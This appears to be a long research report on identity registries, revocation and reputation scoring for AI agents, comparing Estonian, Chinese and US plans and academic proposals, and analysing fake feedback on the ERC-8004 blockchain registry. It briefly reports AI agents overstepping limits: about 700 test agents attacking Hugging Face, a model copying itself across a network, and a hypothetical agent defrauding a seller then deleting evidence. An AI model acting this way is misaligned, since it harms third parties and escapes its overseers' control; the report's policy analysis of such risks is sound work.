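The discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require providers of AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents use a platform's interface for agents. Warner's press release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), calls this a registry "for trusted AI agents", although the draft registers providers rather than agents. A provider is anyone who offers or operates such an agent, including a person who runs one only for their own use.

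Registration could be quite easy. The FTC may let providers attest to their own compliance, after which the FTC or a recognised certification body has up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear on whether the agents can use the platforms in the meantime. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, though others could rebut this with evidence. The draft bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from a single provider or platform. But a certifier could still earn all its revenue from the companies it certifies, as long as no single company paid more than half, and this might tempt it to be as careless as TRUSTe was with its privacy seals.

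Registered agents would have several duties, most of which protect the agent's own user. An agent must keep the user's data safe, follow the user's directions and not enrich itself at the user's expense. It must also record what it does, but only the user has a right to see these records, and the user can order the agent to delete them. An agent that tricked a seller into shipping oak without payment might still be loyal to the buyer it works for, and the buyer could then order it to delete the evidence.

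The draft relies mainly on platforms to deal with fraud against others. A platform may shut out an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". It may also refuse agents whose provider hasn't registered, whose user has withdrawn consent or that don't meet its security and privacy standards. It has to admit all other agents, so a marketplace might not be allowed to exclude an agent for a single fraud, which would make a first fraud much less risky to commit.

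When a platform refuses an agent under its security and privacy standards, it must report its reasons to the provider and the FTC. The provider gets a chance to fix the problem, provisionally within 14 days, and can appeal. The public can read the report with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. Of the government plans, this comes closest to a public record of misconduct. However, the draft doesn't require such a report when a platform excludes an agent for repeated fraud, even though that is what the next seller would most want to know about.

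The FTC could also deregister a provider if the provider or its agents breach their duties. For this purpose, the draft attributes a pattern of violations by any one agent to its provider. Deregistration is a blunt penalty because if a million people used the same company's shopping agent, they would all lose access over what some of its agents had done. That gives large providers a strong reason to supervise their agents, but it may make the FTC reluctant to deregister those providers. Fines are more flexible, and the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation.

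The bill would also leave many agents out. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that operate a user's browser and so appear to the platform as the user. It also doesn't cover agents that deal directly with each other, such as the furniture maker's and the oak seller's. In presenting the bill, Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's own test agents carried out. The registry probably wouldn't have covered those agents, because no consumer had authorised them to use a platform.

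Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, has separately called for agent identities inside government. These could help agencies control what their own agents can access, but they wouldn't help a private buyer check a stranger's agent.

### How the plans compare

The Estonian column follows Ilves's account where the government has not yet announced any details.

| | Estonia | China | United States |
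|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Announced | Adopted as voluntary guidance; first codes in circulation | Bill before a Senate committee |
| What the ID identifies | An owner's machine identity, which many agents can share | A single agent | The company or person that provides an agent |
| Who must register | Nobody so far; owners would request an identity | Nobody so far; codes may become mandatory | Providers whose agents use large platforms' interfaces |
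| Who may query | Undecided; services that rely on a mandate would have to check it | Agents check each other before working together | Platforms can verify registration; public access undecided |
| Behavioural history | Auditable actions, but no shared record of conduct | No shared record so far; auditing standards planned | Agent's records open only to its user; public reports of some refusals |
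| What revocation does | Ends the authority to act for the owner | Makes the agent fail identity checks | Ends access for all the provider's agents |

The plans also differ in who decides on revocation. In Estonia's existing system, the person who grants a mandate can limit or end it, and Ilves expects machine identities to work the same way. This protects an owner whose agent goes wrong, but it doesn't protect the furniture maker from a timber company that told its agent to take deposits and ship nothing, because that company has no reason to end the mandate.

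In China, the registration service provider can suspend or revoke an agent's code without the owner's agreement. The ministry lists these powers but not the grounds for using them. A provider might revoke a code only when someone steals the agent's credentials, or it might also act on complaints about undelivered goods. The US draft gives much more specific grounds, but most concern harm to the agent's own user.

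News of a revocation also takes time to reach others. The US draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to find or develop standards for communicating revocations in real time and for checking an agent's identity and registration status. The institute may need longer, because its existing project on agent identity is still in the planning stage.

### Whether the next buyer would find out

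Suppose the oak seller keeps the furniture maker's $2,000 and offers the same oak to another buyer a week later. Under the Estonian design, the furniture maker could show which company had authorised the sale and take that company to court, but the second buyer would also see a valid mandate. Under the Chinese standards, the furniture maker could trace the agent by its code, but the second buyer would learn of the fraud only if the provider had suspended that code. The US registry would have no record of the deal unless it took place on a large platform.

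The current plans provide authorisation and traceability, but not the shared record of agents' past behaviour that decentralised enforcement needs. This is reasonable for governments that mainly want people to be able to delegate tasks safely and find out who is responsible when something goes wrong, since neither goal requires a record of how agents treat strangers.

A registration status could still serve as a very short history, with "registered" and "revoked" as labels of the kind Kandori described. This would work only if cheating a stranger led to revocation, buyers could look up the status, and the cheat could not easily register again.

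Estonia has the best starting point for the last of these. Its residents can't simply swap their personal code for a new one after a bad deal. If each resident could have only one machine identity, it would resemble the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed, except that the issuer would know who owned it. The protection would be weaker for companies, because their directors can found new ones. The US draft has the same weakness. It leaves the procedures for deregistration to the FTC and doesn't mention how to stop a deregistered provider from returning as a new company.

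Estonia could also add a register of unpaid judgments against machine identities with little technical work, because its registries already file records under shared numbers. Doing so would be much harder politically. If an owner used the same number everywhere, any service that saw it could combine its records with those of other services, which pairwise pseudonymous identifiers are meant to prevent.

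China may come closer as it develops its standards. The ministry promises that users will be able to see each agent's "trust level", but doesn't explain who would set it or whether it would depend on past conduct. If the level were based on a security test at registration, the furniture maker couldn't use it to find out about late deliveries. According to SESEC, the standards body also plans documents on auditing agents and on trading, which could require companies to record how deals turned out. The standards body has not said whether these documents will be mandatory.

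Small changes to the draft US bill would make a considerable difference. Congress could extend the public reports to cover exclusions for fraud and require the reports to name the provider. The bill already lets users, platforms and agents complain to the FTC about breaches, but it doesn't require the FTC to publish the complaints. If it did, other platforms could learn from them before a pattern of breaches was serious enough for deregistration. Platforms would also need some protection against false complaints.

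None of these changes would help much with sellers in other countries, whom buyers have the least chance of taking to court. The Chinese ministry argues that international protocols for connecting agents do not fully meet its industry's needs, and China is promoting its own standards abroad, starting with an English translation and cooperation with Southeast Asian countries. SESEC expects China to propose them to international standards bodies later. Warner's bill would have the US choose or write its own standards, and Estonia's design relies on a national numbering system. Unless the registries recognise one another's IDs, a purchasing agent in Ohio could receive a valid Chinese identity code and be unable to check it.

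## Whether the issuer should be a government

All three plans put a government in charge of the system, but a "central body" for agent IDs would have three separate jobs: verifying who the principal is, issuing the agent's ID and, if IDs are to support reputation, keeping a record of how agents behave.

Companies already get similar services from three kinds of organisation. The state registers a company, a bank issues payment cards to its staff, and a credit reference agency tracks whether it pays its bills. The bank doesn't need the state's approval for each card, and the state has no say in the company's credit score. A government could likewise do one of the three jobs for AI agents without doing the others.

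### The case for a public register

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has called for government registration of agents since at least 2024. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), she raised the problem of an agent that takes a customer's deposit and disappears. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she develops the argument from how lawsuits begin.

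To sue the timber company, the furniture maker has to deliver legal papers to it. This is easy because a company must register in each US state where it does business and name someone there to accept such papers, so the furniture maker doesn't have to track down the shareholders. AI agents have no such register. In 2025, shopping agents such as OpenAI's Operator still needed their users to enter a name and card details for every purchase, so the seller knew who was buying. An agent that works alone for days may leave no record of who it is working for.

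Hadfield wants the law to require agents to have a public, lasting and traceable ID. If legislators make the user or the model's developer liable for what an agent does, the ID register has to record who that person or company is. If they let agents own property and be sued, it also has to record which assets belong to which agent. Only a state can create a legal entity of that kind. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering one and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July.

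Hadfield thinks a private scheme can't replace a public register because it governs only its members and the parties to a transaction. If the furniture maker and the oak seller both use a private marketplace, they have accepted its rules, so it can order a refund. But suppose the seller's agent, while looking for customers, sends so many requests to a sawmill's website that the site crashes. The sawmill never joined the marketplace and has no right to ask it who owns the agent. Under a public register, the sawmill would have the same right to an answer as anyone else.

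The state could also revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law. If the law required counterparties to check registrations, the agent would quickly lose its economic value. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch".

### The case for leaving most of it to companies

Alan Chan, who co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents* with Hadfield and others, sees a much smaller role for government. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan asks which systems companies would build without being told to. People prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to offer spending limits and permissions that users can withdraw. Website operators want to keep out spam while letting in agents that buy things, so they need ways to tell agents apart. Agents are also more useful if they can deal safely with strangers, which gives developers a reason to build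 reputation systems.

If Chan is right, companies will issue IDs and keep records of conduct on their own initiative, and will need a government only to help verify the principal. If the timber company wants its agent to show buyers an official ID, buyers must be able to check that the ID is genuine. The government could let them do so by publishing the key needed to check its signatures, which would cost little if it already issues digital IDs.

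Chan is less sure how well private systems would work. They might be insecure, favour some agents over others or fail to work with rival systems. A business can't transfer its profile from Google Maps to Yelp, and an agent's good record might be just as hard to move. Chan wants governments to watch for such problems and step in if they appear, for example by regulating companies or setting up trusted institutions. But governments may not be good at building these systems, and people may avoid a government-run one because they fear surveillance or censorship.

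Experience so far supports part of this argument. Private developers built the ERC-8004 blockchain registry without a government mandate, but its placeholder entries and easily faked reputations show that an incentive to build a registry doesn't guarantee that buyers can rely on it.

### Where they disagree

Chan and Hadfield agree that it should be possible to trace an agent's actions to a person or company. With other colleagues, they argue that this builds trust and discourages misuse. Hadfield does not insist that the state run everything. The design from the August workshop uses a third-party registry and needs no new law to start.

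Chan and Hadfield differ over people who never chose to deal with an agent. Chan's argument works best when the person who benefits from an ID is a customer of someone who can provide it, which the sawmill with the crashed website is not. Chan accepts that companies have weaker incentives to guard against large-scale failures, because users seldom choose an agent for its effect on other people. The United States, for instance, created its Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the 2008 crisis. The same reasoning applies to small harms to strangers, so Chan's own account of incentives considerably supports Hadfield's argument.

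Chan and Hadfield also differ over timing. Chan would wait for evidence that private systems are failing. Hadfield argues, in the case of advanced AI models, that governments need registration to get the evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to register agents early: if an agent registers late, there is no record of who authorised its earlier actions. But standards bodies haven't yet agreed on what an agent's identifier should refer to, so a law passed today could settle on the wrong answer.

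A fairly narrow law would give outsiders much of what Hadfield wants if it required every registry, public or private, to name an agent's principal under a court order, even when the person asking isn't a member. The sawmill could then find the owner of any registered agent. It still couldn't find an owner who had joined no registry, so the main question left between Chan and Hadfield is whether registration should be compulsory.

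### Accredited registries

Blycha and colleagues point out that a government that wants a register can set requirements and accredit an independent body that meets them, without building, funding or running the register itself. They want this body to be independent of every company that builds or uses agents, so that nobody has to take a company's word about its own agents. It would owe a court or regulator a duty to keep accurate and confidential records. In their design, a government could replace the registry's software, but it would still depend on whoever maintains the underlying protocols, currently a company called Nooriam.

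In *A critical and timely question*, Dyson describes how a registry could also be built on the internet's address system. A community organisation hopes that ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, will grant it the right to run addresses ending in ".agent". Dyson compares the intended registry to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes public companies submit to outside audits. An agent could avoid this scrutiny by using an address with a different ending, unless enough counterparties insisted on ".agent".

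Hadfield has proposed a more competitive arrangement for AI regulation in general. The government would specify the results it wants and license several private regulators, and each AI company would choose one of them. For agent IDs, the government might require issuers to act on a stolen key within an hour and let each issuer work out how. With several issuers, the government can credibly threaten to revoke a bad issuer's licence, because the others would keep the market running.

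Competing issuers would be tempted to attract customers by checking less, as TRUSTe did with its privacy seals. Hadfield replies that a private regulator that loses its licence loses all its business, but this threat deters carelessness only if the government is good at detecting it.

Having several issuers also makes whitewashing easier. If one revokes the oak seller's ID, the seller can apply to another, so all the issuers need to be able to tell that it is the same principal. Governments are well placed to help because they already register companies, and some also track who runs them. Australia, for example, gives company directors identification numbers, which could help an issuer notice that the director of a new timber company also ran the previous one. The case for a single, official source of identity for principals is therefore stronger than the case for a single issuer of agent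 IDs.

### A global identifier for companies

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system that gives each organisation a unique code. No single government or company controls the system. Public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversee the foundation, and accredited organisations issue the codes. Financial regulators already use the codes to identify firms in official reports, according to *AGTP-LEI* (2026), an Internet-Draft on extending the system to agents.

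GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper, proposes adding agents to it. For the oak seller, the process would look roughly like this:

1. An accredited issuer gives the timber company a signed credential that proves which organisation it is.
2. The company's sales manager receives a credential for that role.
3. The manager signs a mandate that lets the sales agent sell up to $10,000 worth of oak until the end of the year.
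4. The purchasing agent follows the signatures back to the company and checks that nobody has revoked any of them.

The paper considers three possible issuers for the information about the agent itself: the cloud company that runs it, an outside certifier, or the organisation that uses it. GLEIF favours the last, because an organisation may need to create agents for a few minutes and change their permissions as they work, and an outside issuer would slow this down. Agreeing on what counts as one agent would also take a long time, whereas we can already establish which organisation gave an agent its authority.

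This arrangement makes some kinds of fraud harder, because even if the timber company created a thousand agents, all their mandates would lead back to the same code. But a dishonest company could leave its agent's mandate in place, as it could under Estonia's design, so buyers would need to attach their complaints to the company's code.

Identifying the companies involved doesn't always settle who owes the money. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, writes for GLEIF that legal principles already assign responsibility and that the missing part is proof of who stands behind an agent. But the working paper also reports a warning from Thomas Hardjono of MIT that a payment by an agent can involve a consumer, an AI provider, a cloud company, a payment start-up and a bank, and that their obligations are unclear by default. The furniture maker might identify all five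 and still not know which to sue.

GLEIF has an interest in wider use of its system, and its proposal is unfinished. The mandate has no defined format yet, and payment companies have no standard way to check a mandate. The paper also leaves open whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent.

### Registration in return for a benefit

Companies might register their agents voluntarily if they benefited from doing so. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration based on corporate law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records details such as the agent's purpose, who is responsible for it and how much autonomy it has. In return, the agent's owner receives legal protections, including limits on liability, which courts could set aside in cases of abuse.

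Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the agent causes a loss. The owner would post the bond through a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out when set conditions are met, and would also accept a procedure for settling disputes. If the oak never arrived, the furniture maker could claim its $2,000 from the bond, even if the timber company had disappeared.

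Werbach expects the register to give insurers enough information to insure agents, and the system to sustain itself without government mandates. But a private registry can't limit what its members owe to outsiders. If the sales agent crashed the sawmill's website, the sawmill could still sue the owner for the full loss unless legislators or courts recognised the limit on the owner's liability. Werbach's system therefore needs some help from the state, even if registration is voluntary.

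The table shows who would do each of the three jobs under these proposals.

| Proposal | Verifies the principal | Issues the agent's ID | Keeps a record of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Public register | Public register | No shared record, but the state can revoke registration |
| Chan | Companies, with access to government ID checks | Companies | Private reputation systems |
| Blycha and colleagues | State or accredited registrar | State or accredited registrar | Logs open only to the parties involved |
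| GLEIF | Accredited issuer | The organisation that uses the agent | Signed log of the agent's actions |
| Werbach | Blockchain register | Blockchain register | No shared record, but insurers can assess the agent |

Most of these proposals would give buyers little information about how a seller had treated earlier customers. Filling this gap with a government file on every agent would probably be a mistake, because the same body could then decide both who may trade and what everyone else hears about them. If several private record-keepers instead used the same official identity for each principal, buyers could compare their records.

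### An issuer that abuses its position

Governments have used intermediaries to shut out lawful businesses. Broughel describes Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department launched in 2013 to pressure banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other legal businesses. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging that it hurt legitimate firms. An official who could get agent IDs revoked would have similar power over any business that relied on agents.

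Broughel nevertheless defends enforcement through intermediaries when there is no other way to reach a wrongdoer. The rules should be set openly by law and target conduct that nobody defends. For agent IDs, this means a statute should list the grounds for revocation, and the issuer should give its reasons and allow an appeal to someone independent. If a key is stolen, the issuer could suspend the ID at once, without waiting for a hearing, and then have to justify its decision within a few days.

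Appeals are less useful against informal pressure, because there may be no official decision to appeal. Having several issuers doesn't solve this either. There were many banks in 2013, but the government could influence all of them. A rule that issuers must publish every government request to drop a customer would help more, though a government determined to act in secret could ignore it.

A dominant company could abuse the system too. Tech Policy Press reports Amazon's complaint that an agent from the AI company Perplexity presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Reliable IDs would show whether a visitor is an agent, but they would also make it easy for a marketplace with its own shopping agent to turn away a rival's. Chan raises the same concern about infrastructure providers that also develop agents. Marketplaces should therefore not decide which agents can get an ID. Warner's bill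 would require large platforms to admit registered agents on fair terms.

The issuer could also track agents' owners. The body that verifies owners knows their names, the one that answers live checks can see who is about to deal with whom, and the record-keeper knows how the deals turned out. An organisation that did all three jobs would have a detailed record of each owner's dealings through agents. Separate bodies would each see only part of this, especially if the record-keeper used codes instead of names, as Blycha and colleagues propose for their registry.

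Investigators would sometimes need to put the parts together. GLEIF describes a payment system whose developers plan to let investigators with a valid legal request see the full history of one account, while other accounts stay confidential. The data escrow in the August workshop's design could limit disclosure in the same way. This would protect owners from a curious employee or a hacker who broke into one of the bodies, but would protect them much less from a government that controls the courts.

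### Costs that favour large firms

Suppose verifying a company costs $300 a year. A bank with 50,000 agents would pay less than a cent per agent, while a carpenter with one agent would pay $300. Charging per agent would be fairer to the carpenter, but it would also encourage companies to run many agents under one ID, which would make the records less informative.

Bonds and capital requirements can be a heavier burden. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson consider whether agents should have to hold assets that they could lose for bad behaviour. They warn that such a requirement works like a tax. If US banks had to meet an 80% capital requirement, much of their lending would move to less regulated firms. Similarly, if every timber seller needed a large bond, small sellers might choose not to register.

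Governments could offer basic verification for free, since they already hold much of the information needed. Issuers could then require a bond only from agents that take large deposits. An insurer could provide the bond for a premium, so the carpenter wouldn't have to tie up $2,200. New firms would probably pay a higher premium because they have no record, much as newcomers pay dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

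Small firms may also struggle to run the system. GLEIF prefers large organisations to hold their own agents' keys, but thinks hosting by a cloud company suits smaller ones better. The cloud company would then hold the keys, and a small firm might find it hard to leave. Accreditation rules could prevent this by requiring issuers to let customers take their IDs and records elsewhere.

### Registries in different countries

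Hadfield worries that private schemes will divide the market into separate groups, but national registers could also divide it, by country. Foreign sellers could register in every country where they do business, as companies often have to do already. An oak exporter selling to 30 countries might then need 30 registrations, which would again favour large firms.

Mutual recognition would avoid this, but it requires legal recognition as well as compatible software. A purchasing agent in Ohio might be able to check the signature on a Chinese ID, but an Ohio court might still give the ID no legal weight. *Organizational Identity for Cross-border Digital Trade* (Marin and Castellani, 2025) addresses both the technical and legal problems by using GLEIF's digital credential within a United Nations model law on recognising identity services across borders. A model law is a template, so it has legal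 force only in countries that adopt it.

The GLEIF system has the advantage of already working in many countries. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a test with the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. According to GLEIF, the test showed that companies could reuse one credential in several jurisdictions, which could spare them repeated identity checks. The test covered companies opening accounts and making payments, so it doesn't show that rival governments would accept each other's agent IDs.

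Even countries that recognise each other's IDs may disagree about when to revoke them. One registry might revoke an agent's ID for political reasons, while another might never revoke any, to attract business. Cowen and Pearson suggest that the risk of dealing with an agent could depend on the country that issued its credentials. Buyers could accept a foreign registry's proof of identity but judge its revocations for themselves. The furniture maker might trust a lenient registry to identify the seller but still ask for a bond.

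### Agents that never register

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run agents on it without going through an AI company that could insist on registration. Cowen and Pearson note that thousands of people already run open-source agents on their own machines. Some agents may have no traceable owner, for instance because the owner has died or was a shell company. In a simplified test cited by Blycha and colleagues, where other computers were trivially easy to break into, an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a network in four out of five trials. Such copies would have no reason to apply for an ID.

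Cowen and Pearson compare an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which ports may turn away. Computing companies, banks and other agents could likewise refuse unregistered agents, making it steadily harder to operate outside the system. They concede that agents could still use private hardware or stolen credentials, or pay a person to open an account for them. The system would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Broughel replies that the same is true of identity checks at banks, and that a rule should be judged by whether it improves behaviour at the margin.

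A missing ID is stronger evidence of fraud when more honest sellers register. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 timber sellers are frauds, and 40 of the 50 don't register. If all 950 honest sellers register, every unregistered seller is a fraud, and the furniture maker can avoid them all without losing an honest seller. But if cost or fear of the issuer keeps 300 honest sellers from registering, only 40 of the 340 unregistered sellers are frauds, or about 12%. A purchasing agent that turned them all away would reject more than seven honest sellers for each fraud it avoided.

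## How interaction histories become reputations

Even if the oak seller has a valid ID, the furniture maker doesn't know how earlier customers fared. Someone has to collect evidence about those customers' deals with the seller and condense it into a form a purchasing agent can use.

### Four kinds of evidence

A rating is a counterparty's verdict on a deal, such as four stars out of five. Ratings take little effort to collect and can cover things that no document shows, such as badly dried timber. They are also the easiest evidence to fake. The seller can pose as a satisfied customer, a rival can pose as a cheated one, and a real customer can threaten a bad rating to get a discount.

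A signed transaction log records what both agents agreed to, and neither can alter the terms later. But two agents can collude to sign a deal that never took place, and either can leave out a real one. A third party, such as the haulage firm, would have to sign to confirm that goods were delivered.

An upheld complaint is one that a judge, an arbitrator or a marketplace has examined and accepted. To get a false complaint upheld, a rival has to deceive or bribe whoever decides the case. Many victims of small frauds never complain, though, so an agent with a clean record may still have defrauded people.

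Official incident records come from courts, regulators or the police. If these bodies sign their records, outsiders will find them hard to forge, but a corrupt official could still do so, and a company can hide an incident from the authorities. These records are also rare, since few regulators would open a file on a missing $2,000 deposit.

### From a history to a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn such evidence into a number. If an agent's past deals include r good outcomes and s bad ones, its score is

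(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The beta reputation score estimates the chance that an agent's next deal will go well. It starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, which has the same effect as giving each agent one imaginary good deal and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, and a single good deal raises this to 0.67, not to 1. The imaginary deals matter less as real ones accumulate. The score is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is, given the agent's record.

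A seller with 48 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 49/52, or 0.94. If a bad outcome means losing the whole $2,000 deposit, the furniture maker would lose about $115 on average. The seller's oak would have to be at least that much cheaper than a perfectly reliable seller's.

A seller with 15 good outcomes and no bad ones also scores 0.94, but that score is based on much less evidence. A careful buyer would want to see both counts as well as the score.

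A seller that completes a thousand honest trades worth one dollar each has a score of 1001/1002, or 0.999. If it then takes $10,000 for oak and ships nothing, its score falls to 0.998, which is still higher than that of the honest seller with two failures.

The formula fails here because it treats all deals alike. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that models of this kind give each participant a fixed chance of success. A seller who behaves well only to prepare a fraud has no fixed chance. Jøsang and Ismail knew of a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by rating each other and by making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious and withdrew just before paying.

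### What weighting can repair

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on expensive deals. If every dollar counts as one deal, the seller with a thousand one-dollar trades still scores 0.999 before the fraud, and the score drops to 0.09 only after the victim has lost the money. The furniture maker should instead measure past deals against the one it is considering. If a $10,000 order counts as one deal, the thousand trades together count as a tenth of a deal, and the seller scores almost the same as a newcomer.

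| Record | Score if every deal counts equally | Score if $10,000 of trade counts as one deal |
|---|---|---|
| No deals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 48 good and 2 bad orders of $10,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 good trades of $1 | 0.999 | 0.52 |
| The same, after a $10,000 fraud | 0.998 | 0.35 |

A seller with no bad outcomes needs $80,000 of honest trade to score 0.9 on the second scale, so the fraud takes much longer to prepare. But a seller that trades with companies it owns can produce $80,000 of sales and get the money back.

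A reputation system can also give old feedback less weight. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, each new deal reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, a long perfect record scores 0.92, and one bad deal lowers this to 0.83, so buyers notice quickly when a reliable seller gets worse. But sixteen more good deals bring the score back above 0.9, and the seller could complete sixteen one-dollar trades in an afternoon. Weighting by age therefore needs to be combined with weighting by value, or based on dates instead of the number of deals.

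*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a separate reputation for each type of task, because an agent that reviews code well may be bad at creative writing. Suppose our seller's 50 deals cover five kinds of timber, with ten deals each, and both failures involved oak. Its score for oak is then 0.75, compared with 0.94 overall, which is useful to the furniture maker. But each score is based on fewer deals, and a good seller has to start from 0.5 again whenever it offers something new.

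Finally, a rating can count for more if the rater has a good reputation. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, feedback from a rater without any good record has no weight. This excludes new fake customers, but not fakes that have first praised one another, as the men with the painting did.

The four weights make it slower and more expensive for a seller to build a good record through real, large oak orders and then cheat on the largest one, but they don't prevent it.

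### Inflated ratings on human marketplaces

Ratings can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Improvements by sellers may explain some of the increase, but an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the increase in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards.

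Filippas and colleagues attribute rating inflation to raters' reluctance to harm the seller. Once most sellers have five stars, a four-star rating hurts a seller more, so fewer people are willing to give one, and the average rises further. When one marketplace introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid while their answers stayed private, but scores began to inflate once the marketplace made the feedback public.

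Inflated ratings can still be informative if bad sellers get slightly fewer top marks than good ones. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings identified a seller's type correctly with more than 95% probability. This is encouraging when sellers are consistently good or bad, but less helpful when a seller deals honestly on small orders in order to cheat on a large one.

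AI agents could avoid some rating inflation by reporting facts, such as the delivery date, instead of giving star ratings. If they give overall judgements, they might be as lenient as people, especially when their principals want to deal with the same seller again.

### ERC-8004: reputation with IDs that anyone can create

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It has three registries, for agents' identities, feedback on agents and independent checks of their work. Anyone can register an agent or leave feedback for a small transaction fee. The only restriction on raters is that owners and operators can't rate their own agents, but they can get round this by using another address, the blockchain's equivalent of an account number.

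*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and feedback record on three blockchains, from each one's launch to 13 May 2026. The researchers also downloaded the files these records pointed to and examined payments. The third registry was not yet in use.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
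| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Addresses that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of these addresses flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About one in five of the 173,473 registered agents had any feedback. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 addresses wrote an average of 387 records each.

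The researchers flagged addresses as coordinated if they had received their first money from the same source. This doesn't prove coordination, because strangers can also share a source. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels each time, which looks much more like software than customers. Without the flagged feedback, 82% of the rated agents would have no feedback.

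A rater who submits a lot of feedback isn't necessarily dishonest. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, studied the first 10,000 agents, all of which registered within eight hours on launch day. Over about ten weeks, they received 980 feedback records from 197 addresses, with 645 coming from a single address. Nearly all of those 645 were labelled as measuring trust or whether the agent was running, and Liu attributes such feedback to automated monitoring. A buyer could mistake these records for reviews from satisfied customers, but they aren't evidence of whether the agents complete the work they are hired to do.

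Very little ERC-8004 feedback comes with evidence of a deal. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of records included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever made the type of payment that agents there commonly use.

The scores don't measure the same thing either. Some raters scored agents from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and others entered the agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary is a plain average, and raters can enter almost any number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

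The registry has kept growing, but these problems remain. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. Only 21,872 addresses had written the 505,567 feedback records, and a single address had written all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity behind them.

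These registries don't show how reputation would work in a busy market. Among the agents on Base that the researchers could match to payments, the median had received only $0.70 in total. With so few real customers, there is little honest feedback to outweigh the fakes. More trade would bring more honest feedback, but it would also make faking worthwhile for more people.

### Whether limited IDs would cure this

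Shen and colleagues describe two ways registrations multiply. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses registered barely more than one agent each, while on Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 each. They argue that limiting registrations per address wouldn't stop the first pattern, and that charging fees or requiring proof that each owner is human wouldn't stop the second.

A principal that has passed a check once could still register dozens of agents. Registration fees would make this more expensive, since 30 agents would require 30 fees, but they may not prevent it. Ethereum came third in registrations despite being by far the most expensive network. An issuer that knows which IDs belong to the same principal could deal with mass registration whether or not fees deter it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends a similar measure, which is to cap how much each principal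 can influence a score, however many addresses it uses.

Such a cap would make fake praise much more expensive. Ten fake ratings now cost less than a dollar. If verifying a company costs $300, ten fake customers would cost $3,000, which is more than the oak seller's $2,000 deposit. But a fraudster could use the same ten companies to praise many sellers, and real companies could agree to praise one another. Limited IDs would therefore stop most mass-produced feedback, but not collusion between a few real firms.

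Requiring proof of payment would help against fake reviews from people who never bought anything, but the same money can circulate through repeated payments. Shen and colleagues found that $103,687 moved through an agent payment system on Base on one day in December 2025, and at least 42% of that total was the same money counted again. In one chain of payments, $9,997 was split in half at each step. An issuer could expose some of this, because it would know when buyer and seller have the same owner.

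Limited IDs would not prevent incompatible scales or absurd scores, but these problems are easier to fix. The registry could define what each score measures, reject values outside the permitted range, and use the median instead of the average so that one extreme rating has little effect.

### Private identifiers and shared records

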